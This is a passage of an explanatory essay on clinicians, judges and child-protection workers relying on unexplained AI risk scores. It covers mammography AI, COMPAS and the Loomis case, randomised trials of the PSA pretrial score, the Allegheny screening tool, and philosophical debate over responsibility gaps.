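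Ghassemi and colleagues argue for relying on careful validation instead of explanations. Nicolson and colleagues quote the view that testing a model on data from inside and outside the hospital is "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". To decide whether to rely on a model, a hospital should measure how often it is right, for which patients and on which machines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a talk in which Ghassemi did recommend explanations for auditing systems and catching flaws and biases.

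Cinà and colleagues offer several replies:

- The problem is worst for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. If a model that uses health records reports that it relied on a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it makes sense.
- Validation and explanation are compatible. A hospital can demand a thorough trial and still want to know what the model responds to.
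- Trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. Explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial.
- Clinicians who see odd reasons in individual cases can report them, which may expose a fault that affects many patients.

Cinà and colleagues also respond to a common comparison with drugs, some of which doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. They point out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how complex equipment can fail. They compare clinicians who misread explanations to researchers, who often misuse statistical significance tests, and note that the remedy there is training.

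In the first reply, Cinà and colleagues concede most of the argument as it applies to radiology. They accept that when a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. The fourth reply is more useful to a radiologist, but it depends on clinicians noticing when a model's reasons are odd, and heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

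Validation can't show whether a particular flagged woman has cancer either, only that about 8% of flagged women do. Validation results can also go out of date, as the London sites found when Google's system used a threshold chosen on older scans. But the limits of validation can be measured, because a hospital can count how often flags are wrong. It doesn't know how often a convincing heatmap accompanies a wrong score unless somebody tests for it.

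### Showing uncertainty instead

Showing the uncertainty of a score helps clinicians judge how far to rely on it, even without an explanation of the score. The orthopaedics review *Who Is the Surgeon Now* suggests that showing uncertainty may matter more than adding explanations afterwards, because clinicians need to know when not to trust an output, for example when an image shows a rare variant or metal from earlier surgery.

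Such a display helps only if the stated uncertainty is reliable. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the AI missed an abnormality on one examination and reported 99.3% confidence in its wrong answer. A model that has learned a shortcut can be equally confident for a bad reason. Even a reasonable probability can be hard to use. Agarwal and colleagues found that mid-range scores made radiologists' readings worse.

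Prinster and Mahmood's simulated AI also displayed a confidence level, between 65% and 94%. This level had no significant effect on how confident the physicians were or how useful they found the advice. But the researchers had chosen the numbers at random, so physicians lost no useful information by ignoring them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how physicians would respond to a confidence level that predicted errors.

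*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a framework presented at the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026. The framework sorts mammograms into three zones. In the first, the AI's positive prediction is reliable, and in the second, its negative prediction is reliable. In the third, the AI is uncertain, and the software suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

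| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who really have no cancer. Specificity, the share of positive results that were correct, and overall AUC did not differ significantly. (The summary of Hall's article gives the framework's sensitivity as 93%.)

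The comparison with unassisted reading suggests that the team tested readers as well as the model, but Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies and validation in varied screening populations. Hall does not report how many readers took part or how they responded when the guidance was wrong. The improvement in sensitivity is large, but it doesn't show that readers became better at rejecting bad scores.

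Cancer was also far more common in the test than in routine screening. About a third of the mammograms that unassisted readers cleared showed cancer, so by rough arithmetic around half of all the women in the test had it, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in screening. At the screening rate, nearly every cleared mammogram is normal under any method, and readers who expect so few cancers may respond differently to the zones.

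In the uncertain zone, readers are supposed to decide as if there were no AI. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' later study did not fully manage this when the researchers withheld doubtful scores. The zone for reliable negative predictions carries a different risk. If the AI misses a cancer and places the mammogram there, the reader sees a low score and an assurance that it is reliable.

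## Do the same problems arise in courts and child protection?

Some judges and child protection workers also see a risk score before they decide. Unlike a mammogram score, which concerns whether a woman has cancer on the day of the scan, these scores are forecasts. A defendant's score, for example, concerns what he might do in the future.

### What a court score predicts

American courts mostly use scores soon after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the person until trial, and at sentencing.

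The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). It rates a person's risk of missing a court date and risk of committing a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag if the risk of a violent offence is high. The inputs are the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and the formula is public. A second formula, which each jurisdiction sets, turns the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail (a deposit the person must pay to leave jail) or release on a signed promise to return.

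COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe, rates a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 on three scales: pretrial, general and violent. The rating reflects how people with a similar record tend to behave. Wisconsin's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing on supervision would score medium or high for violence, even if they had never committed a violent offence.

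### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

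Loomis appealed. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court pointed out that Loomis could read the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report, such as the number of his earlier arrests (12), and correct any mistakes. He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

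But Loomis could not find out how much each answer counted. Checking the answers would expose a wrong arrest count, but not a formula that gave arrests too much weight. Loomis also believed COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, while the state believed the software only compared men with other men. The method was secret, so the court could not determine who was right. It ruled that using gender was acceptable either way because it made the scores more accurate.

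The court allowed COMPAS at sentencing within limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community under supervision. Each report must warn the judge that:

- the method is secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
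- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores overstate the risk for minority offenders;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not intend it for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply because a judge may use the score to help assess whether community supervision would be safe, and someone who fails that assessment will usually go to prison. The warnings may also have little effect, since video warnings about medical AI made no significant difference in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' mammography experiment.

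The trial judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". He may have been right, but nobody can check because, like a radiologist who sees the AI output before recording an opinion, he left no record of what he would have decided without the score.

Relying on unexplained scores is also harder to justify with COMPAS than with a good imaging model. A summary cited in the case put COMPAS's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73. If these are AUC values, as is usual for such tools, even the highest is far below the 0.978 of Google's mammography system.

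### Judges with and without a score

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court hearings. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judges were court commissioners, who handle first hearings. They also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and local ties.

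*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The table uses the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the PSA recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
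| PSA recommended release, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judges therefore moved a little towards the recommendations. Whether their decisions got better is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done if released. Random assignment offers a way round this. The share of people who would commit no offence if released should be about the same in both groups. If judges with the PSA release more of those people, they must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer of them. This gives

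change in error rate = change in share released who offend − change in share released who do not

In the 2020 data, judges without the PSA released 705 of 943 people, and 211 of those released went on to offend. Judges with the PSA released 705 of 948, and 202 of those released went on to offend. People who were released and offended made up 22.4% of all cases without the PSA and 21.3% with it, while people who were released and did not offend made up 52.4% and 53.1%. Together, these differences make the error rate just under 2 percentage points lower with the PSA, which chance could easily produce. With updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no change in the error rate. They also estimated that following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed.

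The trial's final report, Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), covers the full period. The PSA changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new offences, judges released 45% on a signed promise when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

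Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented few offences. The design may also have hidden some of the PSA's influence. The same judges decided cases with and without it, so they could have learned which kinds of people got high scores and applied that knowledge when they saw no score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases could alter the measured effect of a score.

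Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases from a second trial, in four Utah counties, where judges were harsher than the PSA. When the PSA recommended release, judges who had not seen it released about 20% of people, and those who had seen it released about 28%. Whether this was an improvement depends partly on values, because the decisions made with the PSA look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail.

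The Utah study also questions what a risk score is for. A high score means a person is likely to offend if released, not that bail would prevent it. Bail might deter only one of two people with the same risk, because the other would offend even with money at stake. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would estimate the outcome under each possible decision, but they have not yet built one.

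Dane County still uses the Public Safety Assessment alongside the criminal complaint and statements from victims and prosecutors (Currin, *Failure to Appear in Court*, 2026). *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports a recent study which found that New York City judges often do not follow their local assessment's recommendations and are not consistent across races.

### Screening calls about children

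In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. The law requires them to investigate some, such as those alleging sexual abuse, but they can choose whether to investigate many others. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from hundreds of items in county records on welfare, criminal justice and health.

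The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A paper from the department (2024) defines it more exactly as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is an official decision, so the model may miss harm that no official discovers and may reproduce any bias in past removals.

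De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the tool's first version, which also predicted whether someone would report the child again. Workers saw the higher of the two scores. If the removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

The tool changed which families the county investigated, but the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. Among cases that met the mandatory standard, the rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. Investigations also led to new services for the family slightly more often, in 21% of cases, up from 18%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed.

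### When a fault made the scores wrong

For more than a year, a technical fault fed some wrong values into the model. Database queries often returned zero even when a family had a relevant history, so some scores were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

Workers largely made up for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have been mandatory whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

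Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. The approval rule may partly explain this, since a worker needed permission to dismiss a high score but not to investigate a low one.

The workers had no explanation of the score, but they had heard the call and could open the county records, where a family's history was correct even if the model had received a zero. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from looking at the original records.

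The study measured errors against the recalculated score, not against what happened to the child. Some scores also differed because information about the family changed after the call. The findings therefore show that workers could often correct for bad data, but they don't show that workers could tell when a properly calculated score was wrong.

### Later evidence on the tool

Later evaluations also lack a direct measure of harm. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. A decision not to investigate would therefore count as accurate if the child was being abused but nobody noticed.

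The evidence on fairness is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the tool came into use. A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union linked the tool to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*. Both findings could be true, because the racial gap in investigation rates could have narrowed slightly and still be large.

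The county introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). The department describes the tool as still in use and has advised other places considering similar ones.

### How these settings compare with imaging

| | Medical imaging | Courts | Child protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone later learn the truth? | Often, through biopsy or follow-up | Mainly for people who are released | Partly, since harm at home can stay hidden |
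| Does the person have information the model lacks? | Sometimes the patient's history, but both use the same image | The police account and sometimes lawyers' arguments | The call and the original records |
| What makes the score opaque? | Mainly complexity | Secrecy for COMPAS; the PSA formula is public | The number of inputs, and a screen that shows only a score |
| Can the affected person contest it? | Yes, by asking another doctor to read the scan | Partly, by correcting facts or arguing against the score | Rarely before an investigation begins |

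A forecast about one person is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a defendant given a 30% risk of offending commits an offence, the forecast may still have been sound, because 3 in 10 such people are expected to offend. After a missed cancer, by contrast, a review panel can check the old mammogram to see whether the tumour was visible.

Extra information helped the Allegheny hotline workers because it let them check the facts behind the score. A radiologist has no equivalent list of facts. This may be one reason why the AI's misses misled the readers in Taib and colleagues' study, while the hotline workers caught many of the scores that were too low.

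The Dane County trial of the PSA suggests that making a score transparent is not enough to improve decisions. Judges could see the PSA's nine inputs and anyone could look up its formula, yet the trial found no gain in accuracy. The trial is only limited evidence about imaging, because the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County and a clear explanation can't make a weak forecast useful. Disclosure would still have helped Loomis challenge the weights behind his score, but it would do little for a patient scored by a complex imaging model.

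The chance to contest a score also depends on the procedure. In Dane County, the prosecution and defence lawyers saw the PSA whenever the judge did. In Utah, judges made the first decision from paper files without a hearing, so a defendant could not respond at that stage even though the formula was public. A family reported to the Allegheny hotline is in a similar position, because the worker uses the call and the records to decide whether to investigate.

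## Does an unexplained score take away anyone's responsibility?

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis could defend the sentence without mentioning COMPAS by pointing to the crime and to Loomis's history. The reader in the invented mammogram case would have no such reasons for recalling the woman. The reader saw no sign of cancer, so she would be acting on a score she can't explain. Some philosophers think nobody would be responsible if such a decision turned out badly. Others reply that doctors have always relied on evidence they couldn't explain and have still answered for their decisions.

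### Control, knowledge and answerability

Most accounts of moral responsibility require control and knowledge. A person has control if she could have acted differently, and knowledge if she knew the relevant facts or should have found them out. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle had control but lacked knowledge, so we excuse her. We don't excuse her if the label was correct and she didn't read it.

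Many philosophers add answerability, the ability to give one's reasons to the person affected. Someone can be answerable or accountable without being to blame.

The reader in the invented case has control, since the clinic's rule lets her decide whether to recall the woman. She has partial knowledge from the image, the flag and perhaps the AI's past record. She is weakest on answerability, because she can't tell the woman what the AI responded to.

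### Matthias's argument for a gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible, though it seems that someone should be. The idea comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. The manual states what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as intended answers for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers for the defect.
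3. A learning machine gets its behaviour from examples or experience instead of written rules. Its designers can't read what it has learned from its weights, so they can only test it.
4. The designers and operators therefore can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
5. When a particular output causes harm, we can't fairly hold any of them responsible for it.
6. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. The gap will therefore remain unless morality and the law find a way to deal with it.

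One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for remote areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If the software wrongly reports cancer in a healthy patient, Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame, because the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error. An expert could check each result and take responsibility for it, but Matthias points out that nobody would need the software if an expert were available.

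In shared reading, an expert is available. The argument therefore applies more directly to autonomous systems such as Vara's, where nobody reads the mammograms that the AI clears.

Step 4 is also weaker for imaging than for some of Matthias's other examples. One is a lift system that keeps adapting to its building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Diagnostic models, by contrast, usually stop learning before regulators clear them (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026, *When the Algorithm Speaks First*). A vendor can't explain an individual score from such a model, but it can measure how often the scores are wrong, and for which patients and scanners.

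Matthias anticipates this reply. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that figure is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. But people are often to blame for harms that they could foresee only as a rate. A driver who speeds through a village and hits someone is to blame, even though he couldn't have known whom he would hit. A vendor that knew its software missed many cancers on one type of scanner and kept quiet would be to blame for those misses, although it couldn't have predicted any particular one. Matthias similarly allows in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly disclosing their dangers.

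Step 5 therefore fails whenever somebody took an unreasonable risk. The argument is left with harms that occur even though everyone took reasonable care.

### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of several problems. The examples in the right-hand column of this table apply the paper's four gaps to breast screening.

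| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | A cancer goes undetected after a series of reasonable decisions |
| Moral accountability | A person's ability to explain her reasons to others | A reader can't tell a woman why the software flagged her |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its conduct to the public | A screening service can't say how a private vendor's model works |
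| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Engineers assume that safety is the hospital's job |

An unexplained score most directly threatens moral accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who diagnoses patients with a system that neither she nor its designers fully understand. The other responsibility gaps can have different causes, such as trade secrets, outsourcing or poor training, so explaining every score perfectly would not close them.

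The culpability gap is also older than AI. Political theorists have long discussed "the problem of many hands", in which many people in an organisation contribute to a bad result but none does enough to deserve the blame. In the invented case, researchers chose the training images, a regulator approved the software, the hospital bought it, someone set the threshold at 0.6, and the reader dismissed the flag. Opacity makes the problem worse because it hides which contribution mattered. A wrong score might come from unrepresentative training images, a new X-ray machine or an unusual tumour.

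Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to worry about responsibility gaps. People who can always escape blame have less incentive to be careful. Victims are less likely to be compensated and may look for a scapegoat.

Others, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call "deflationists", see little new here. Simpson and Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. They think we can accept AI on similar terms if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because engineers have settled what reasonable care means for bridges, but nobody has yet done so for AI.

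Their reply is weaker in breast screening than in many other fields. Programmes already measure the detection rates, recall rates and interval cancers of human readers, so they can judge an AI against an existing standard. But this standard applies to a whole programme, and a reader can't use it to work out what reasonable care requires when she disagrees with the AI's flag.

### The moral crumple zone

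A system can also produce the opposite injustice, in which people blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone (Elish 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). The person absorbs the blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the idea as protecting the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

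Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but American regulations and courts hold the pilots responsible throughout.

The radiologist who signs the report is in a similar position. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) notes that professional guidance consistently holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, and argues that this responsibility becomes ethically strained when they can't realistically question the output. Automation bias adds to the strain because a wrong score can weaken the judgment meant to catch it.

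But a reader who can take a second look, compare earlier mammograms and recall the patient has real control, and blaming her for a careless reading would be fair. The reader becomes a crumple zone if the clinic gives her a few seconds per scan, withholds the AI's error rates and then treats her signature as proof that she checked everything. The next section describes experiments on whether jurors blame readers in this way.

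### Four ways the case could end

The reader can follow the AI or overrule it, and either decision can turn out right or wrong. In all four outcomes, she looked at the mammogram twice and saw nothing suspicious, and the AI scored it 0.8.

| Decision | Result | Reasons she could truthfully give | What she could not truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI and recalls the woman | Cancer | The software flagged the scan, and flagged women have cancer more often than others | That she saw the cancer |
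| Follows the AI and recalls the woman | No cancer | The same | That the scan looked suspicious to her |
| Overrules the AI and reports a normal scan | No cancer | She found nothing on two careful looks, and most flags are false | That she knew why this flag was false |
| Overrules the AI and reports a normal scan | Cancer | The same | That she had ruled out whatever the software responded to |

A reader's reasons for her decision don't depend on the result, because she decides before she knows it. If recalling the woman was reasonable, it was still reasonable when the biopsy found no cancer. Being right doesn't show that she judged well either. Most flags are false, so a reader who dismisses every flag without looking will usually be right.

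If the reader follows the AI, she could truthfully tell the woman, going by the British figures given earlier, that the software had placed her in a group with roughly four times the usual risk of a cancer diagnosis in the next few years. This is a real reason, but it applies equally to every woman in the group and doesn't identify anything specific in this woman's mammogram. The reader can give it only if the clinic has told her the figures.

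If she overrules the AI, she can say that she examined the woman's own scan and found it normal. But this doesn't show that the flag was wrong, because it may have come from a sign she can't see. To explain why she rejected it, she has to rely on the fact that most flags are false, which is also a reason about a group rather than about this woman.

In the worst case, the reader overrules the AI and the woman has cancer. A review panel could then look at the old mammogram. If it shows a tumour that a competent reader should have found, she made an ordinary mistake. The unexplained score doesn't excuse it, especially since the flag gave her an extra reason to look. If the panel can't see the tumour either, she read the image as well as anyone could have. The only remaining criticism is that she should have trusted the score over her own reading, but she had no way to tell whether this was one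 of the few flags that warranted doing so.

Rejecting a flag can also count against the reader later, so she protects herself better by agreeing with the AI. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, recalling everyone the AI flagged would mean recalling 596 healthy women. A score given without reasons can therefore lead to worse decisions long before anyone has to assign blame.

These difficulties mostly disappear when the AI's score matches the reader's own judgment. If she finds the scan suspicious and the score supports that, she can explain her decision by describing what she saw, without citing the score. If she was wrong, a colleague can examine the same finding and tell her why.

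### When the reader can't argue with the score

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) recount a similar disagreement that Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens described in 2020. A dermatologist and an AI diagnose a skin condition differently, with about equal confidence. The dermatologist can't easily decide how much weight to give the AI's diagnosis without knowing how the AI reached it. Grote and Berens tentatively suggest that deferring to the AI would seem reasonable, since it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

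Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, compare a doctor's disagreement with an AI to a disagreement between two doctors. Each doctor can give her reasons, and one may persuade the other or both may decide to order another test. An AI can't give reasons in this sense or respond to the doctor's, so the dispute ends unresolved when somebody picks a side. Kempt and Nagel argue that this puts an unfair burden of proof on the doctor, who has to take the AI's output seriously as evidence but has no way to show that it is mistaken.

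They doubt that explanations would solve the problem, because the doctor has to interpret them using her own assumptions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees, arguing that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. In the invented case, an explanation would help in this way only if it led the reader to a finding she could confirm.

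Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another doctor must give a second opinion if the AI's diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. If the AI's diagnosis agrees, no further step is needed. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it with him. They think the first doctor should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

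In the invented case, a second radiologist would look at the mammogram. The two radiologists could discuss what they saw and both explain their views to the woman. This would make the decision easier to answer for, but might not make it more accurate. In Norway, both radiologists had seen nothing suspicious in about two thirds of the interval cancers that the AI scored highest. In such cases, two radiologists following the rule would have given sincere reasons for the same wrong answer.

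The rule also gives doctors an incentive to avoid disagreement. In a blog post about their paper, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a physician could adjust her diagnosis to match the machine's. One of their remedies is software that only reacts to the doctor's diagnosis, much like the unaided first reading described earlier.

Pozzi and colleagues object to any fixed rule for settling disagreements. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Consulting a second doctor would take time, though the treatment works only if it starts promptly, and the second doctor might recommend a third option. The first doctor could instead reconsider because of the disagreement, and might settle on a short course of blood thinners.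 Pozzi and colleagues also warn against assuming that human overrides are safe. In 2015, five people suffered serious injuries on a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England after staff overruled a computerised safety system.

A screening reader has fewer options, because she must either recall the woman or not. But a recall usually begins with more imaging, which can provide new evidence before anyone considers a biopsy. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes another option, combining the doctor's probabilities with the algorithm's. This wouldn't work with an uncalibrated score such as 0.8, and even a well-calibrated average would give the reader a number to act on but no better explanation for the woman.

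The woman could also make the choice herself, but *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) points out that patients often can't assess either the doctor's judgment or the AI's, so it would be unreasonable to make them decide between the two. If she did choose, the doctor would still have to advise her and give reasons for the advice.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the general demand that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, evidence that the drug worked was enough for doctors to prescribe it.

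London also argues that plausible explanations have done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. A hospital that chose a less accurate model because it was easier to understand could similarly harm patients.

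He doesn't think accuracy on one task justifies using a model for everything. Regulators should limit each system to tasks where tests have shown it is accurate, and hospitals should keep checking it as conditions change. On this view, the people who test and approve a system can be fully accountable without knowing how it works.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, even if she can't follow the process. We rely on memory and eyesight in the same way, without knowing how they work. Pozzi and colleagues, who include Jongsma, describe this as assessing an AI from the outside, using indicators of its reliability. Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief doesn't by itself show what a doctor should do, so she still has to weigh the result against everything else that matters to the patient.

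If they are right, the reader's reason for recalling the woman is better than it first appeared. "Women with this flag have cancer more often" is the same kind of reason as "patients who take lithium have fewer relapses", and patients routinely accept such reasons from their doctors.

Human experts are also partly opaque. A radiologist who recognises a cancer at a glance may be unable to say what gave it away. Hanhart and Zohar accept this but argue that an opaque colleague differs from an opaque model. Other doctors can question the colleague and hold her to account. Her mistakes also vary from patient to patient, whereas a model's mistakes can affect a whole group of patients in every hospital that uses it. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, its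 AUC was 0.63 and it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

### Does a trial justify one contested reading?

Hanhart and Zohar's third difference is that an AI's accuracy describes a population, while a doctor owes her decision to one patient. Taken alone, this objection would also make most prescribing unjustified, because prescribing relies on drug trials, which describe populations too.

The drug analogy has a more specific weakness. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't, so it directly supports giving the drug to similar patients. MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme, and in both, radiologists decided whom to recall. It supports a policy of AI-supported reading in which radiologists may dismiss the software's flags. It didn't compare following a disputed flag with rejecting one, so a radiologist can't cite it to justify either decision.

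Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for such a comparison, because disputed cases differ from typical ones. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a reader 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the reader wrong in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of cases. The reader is right and the AI wrong in 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5%. They disagree in 22% of cases, and the AI is right in 61% of those. A reader who assumed that the AI had a 90% chance of being right in a dispute would greatly overestimate it.

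In screening, the figure is much lower still because cancer is rare. Even a small chance of cancer can justify more imaging, so a low figure isn't enough reason to ignore the flag. But the reader needs to know the cancer rate among women whose flags readers have dismissed, and hospitals rarely know it. PRAIM's follow-up of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected should provide an estimate for one system.

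A further trial could supply the missing justification by randomly assigning women whom the AI had flagged but the readers had cleared to either extra imaging or ordinary screening. If extra imaging helped, a reader who recalled such a woman could cite the same kind of evidence as a doctor who prescribes lithium. The analogy therefore fails because the right evidence is missing, not because opaque evidence can never justify a decision about one person.

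The evidence for a classifier would also need updating. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but a classifier's results can change with a new X-ray machine, a different threshold or a software update. A trial of one version would give weaker support to a reader using the next.

### Who could take responsibility?

One proposal is for someone to accept responsibility before any harm occurs. Matthias describes a version of this for ordinary machines, in which an operator accepts responsibility for what a machine does by switching it on and using it as the manufacturer intended. A clinic could ask the people who read its scans to do the same with AI. But if they had no say in which product it bought, which threshold it chose or how long they had for each scan, they would only be agreeing to take the blame for failures they had little control over. It would be better to ask a director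 who made those decisions to accept responsibility.

Such a promise can create a duty to explain what happened, apologise and put things right, but it can't make someone guilty of a mistake she didn't make. It is therefore a better basis for accountability and compensation than for blame.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose "shared responsibilization", in which the people and organisations involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms even where, strictly speaking, they were not to blame. This suits the problem of many hands, because no single person has to take all the responsibility. Each participant may try to pass responsibility to the others, however, so the arrangement needs to state who answers for what.

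Blaming the AI cannot fill the responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) argues that resentment and similar attitudes towards AI systems are out of place, and that these systems therefore don't undermine our practice of holding people responsible.

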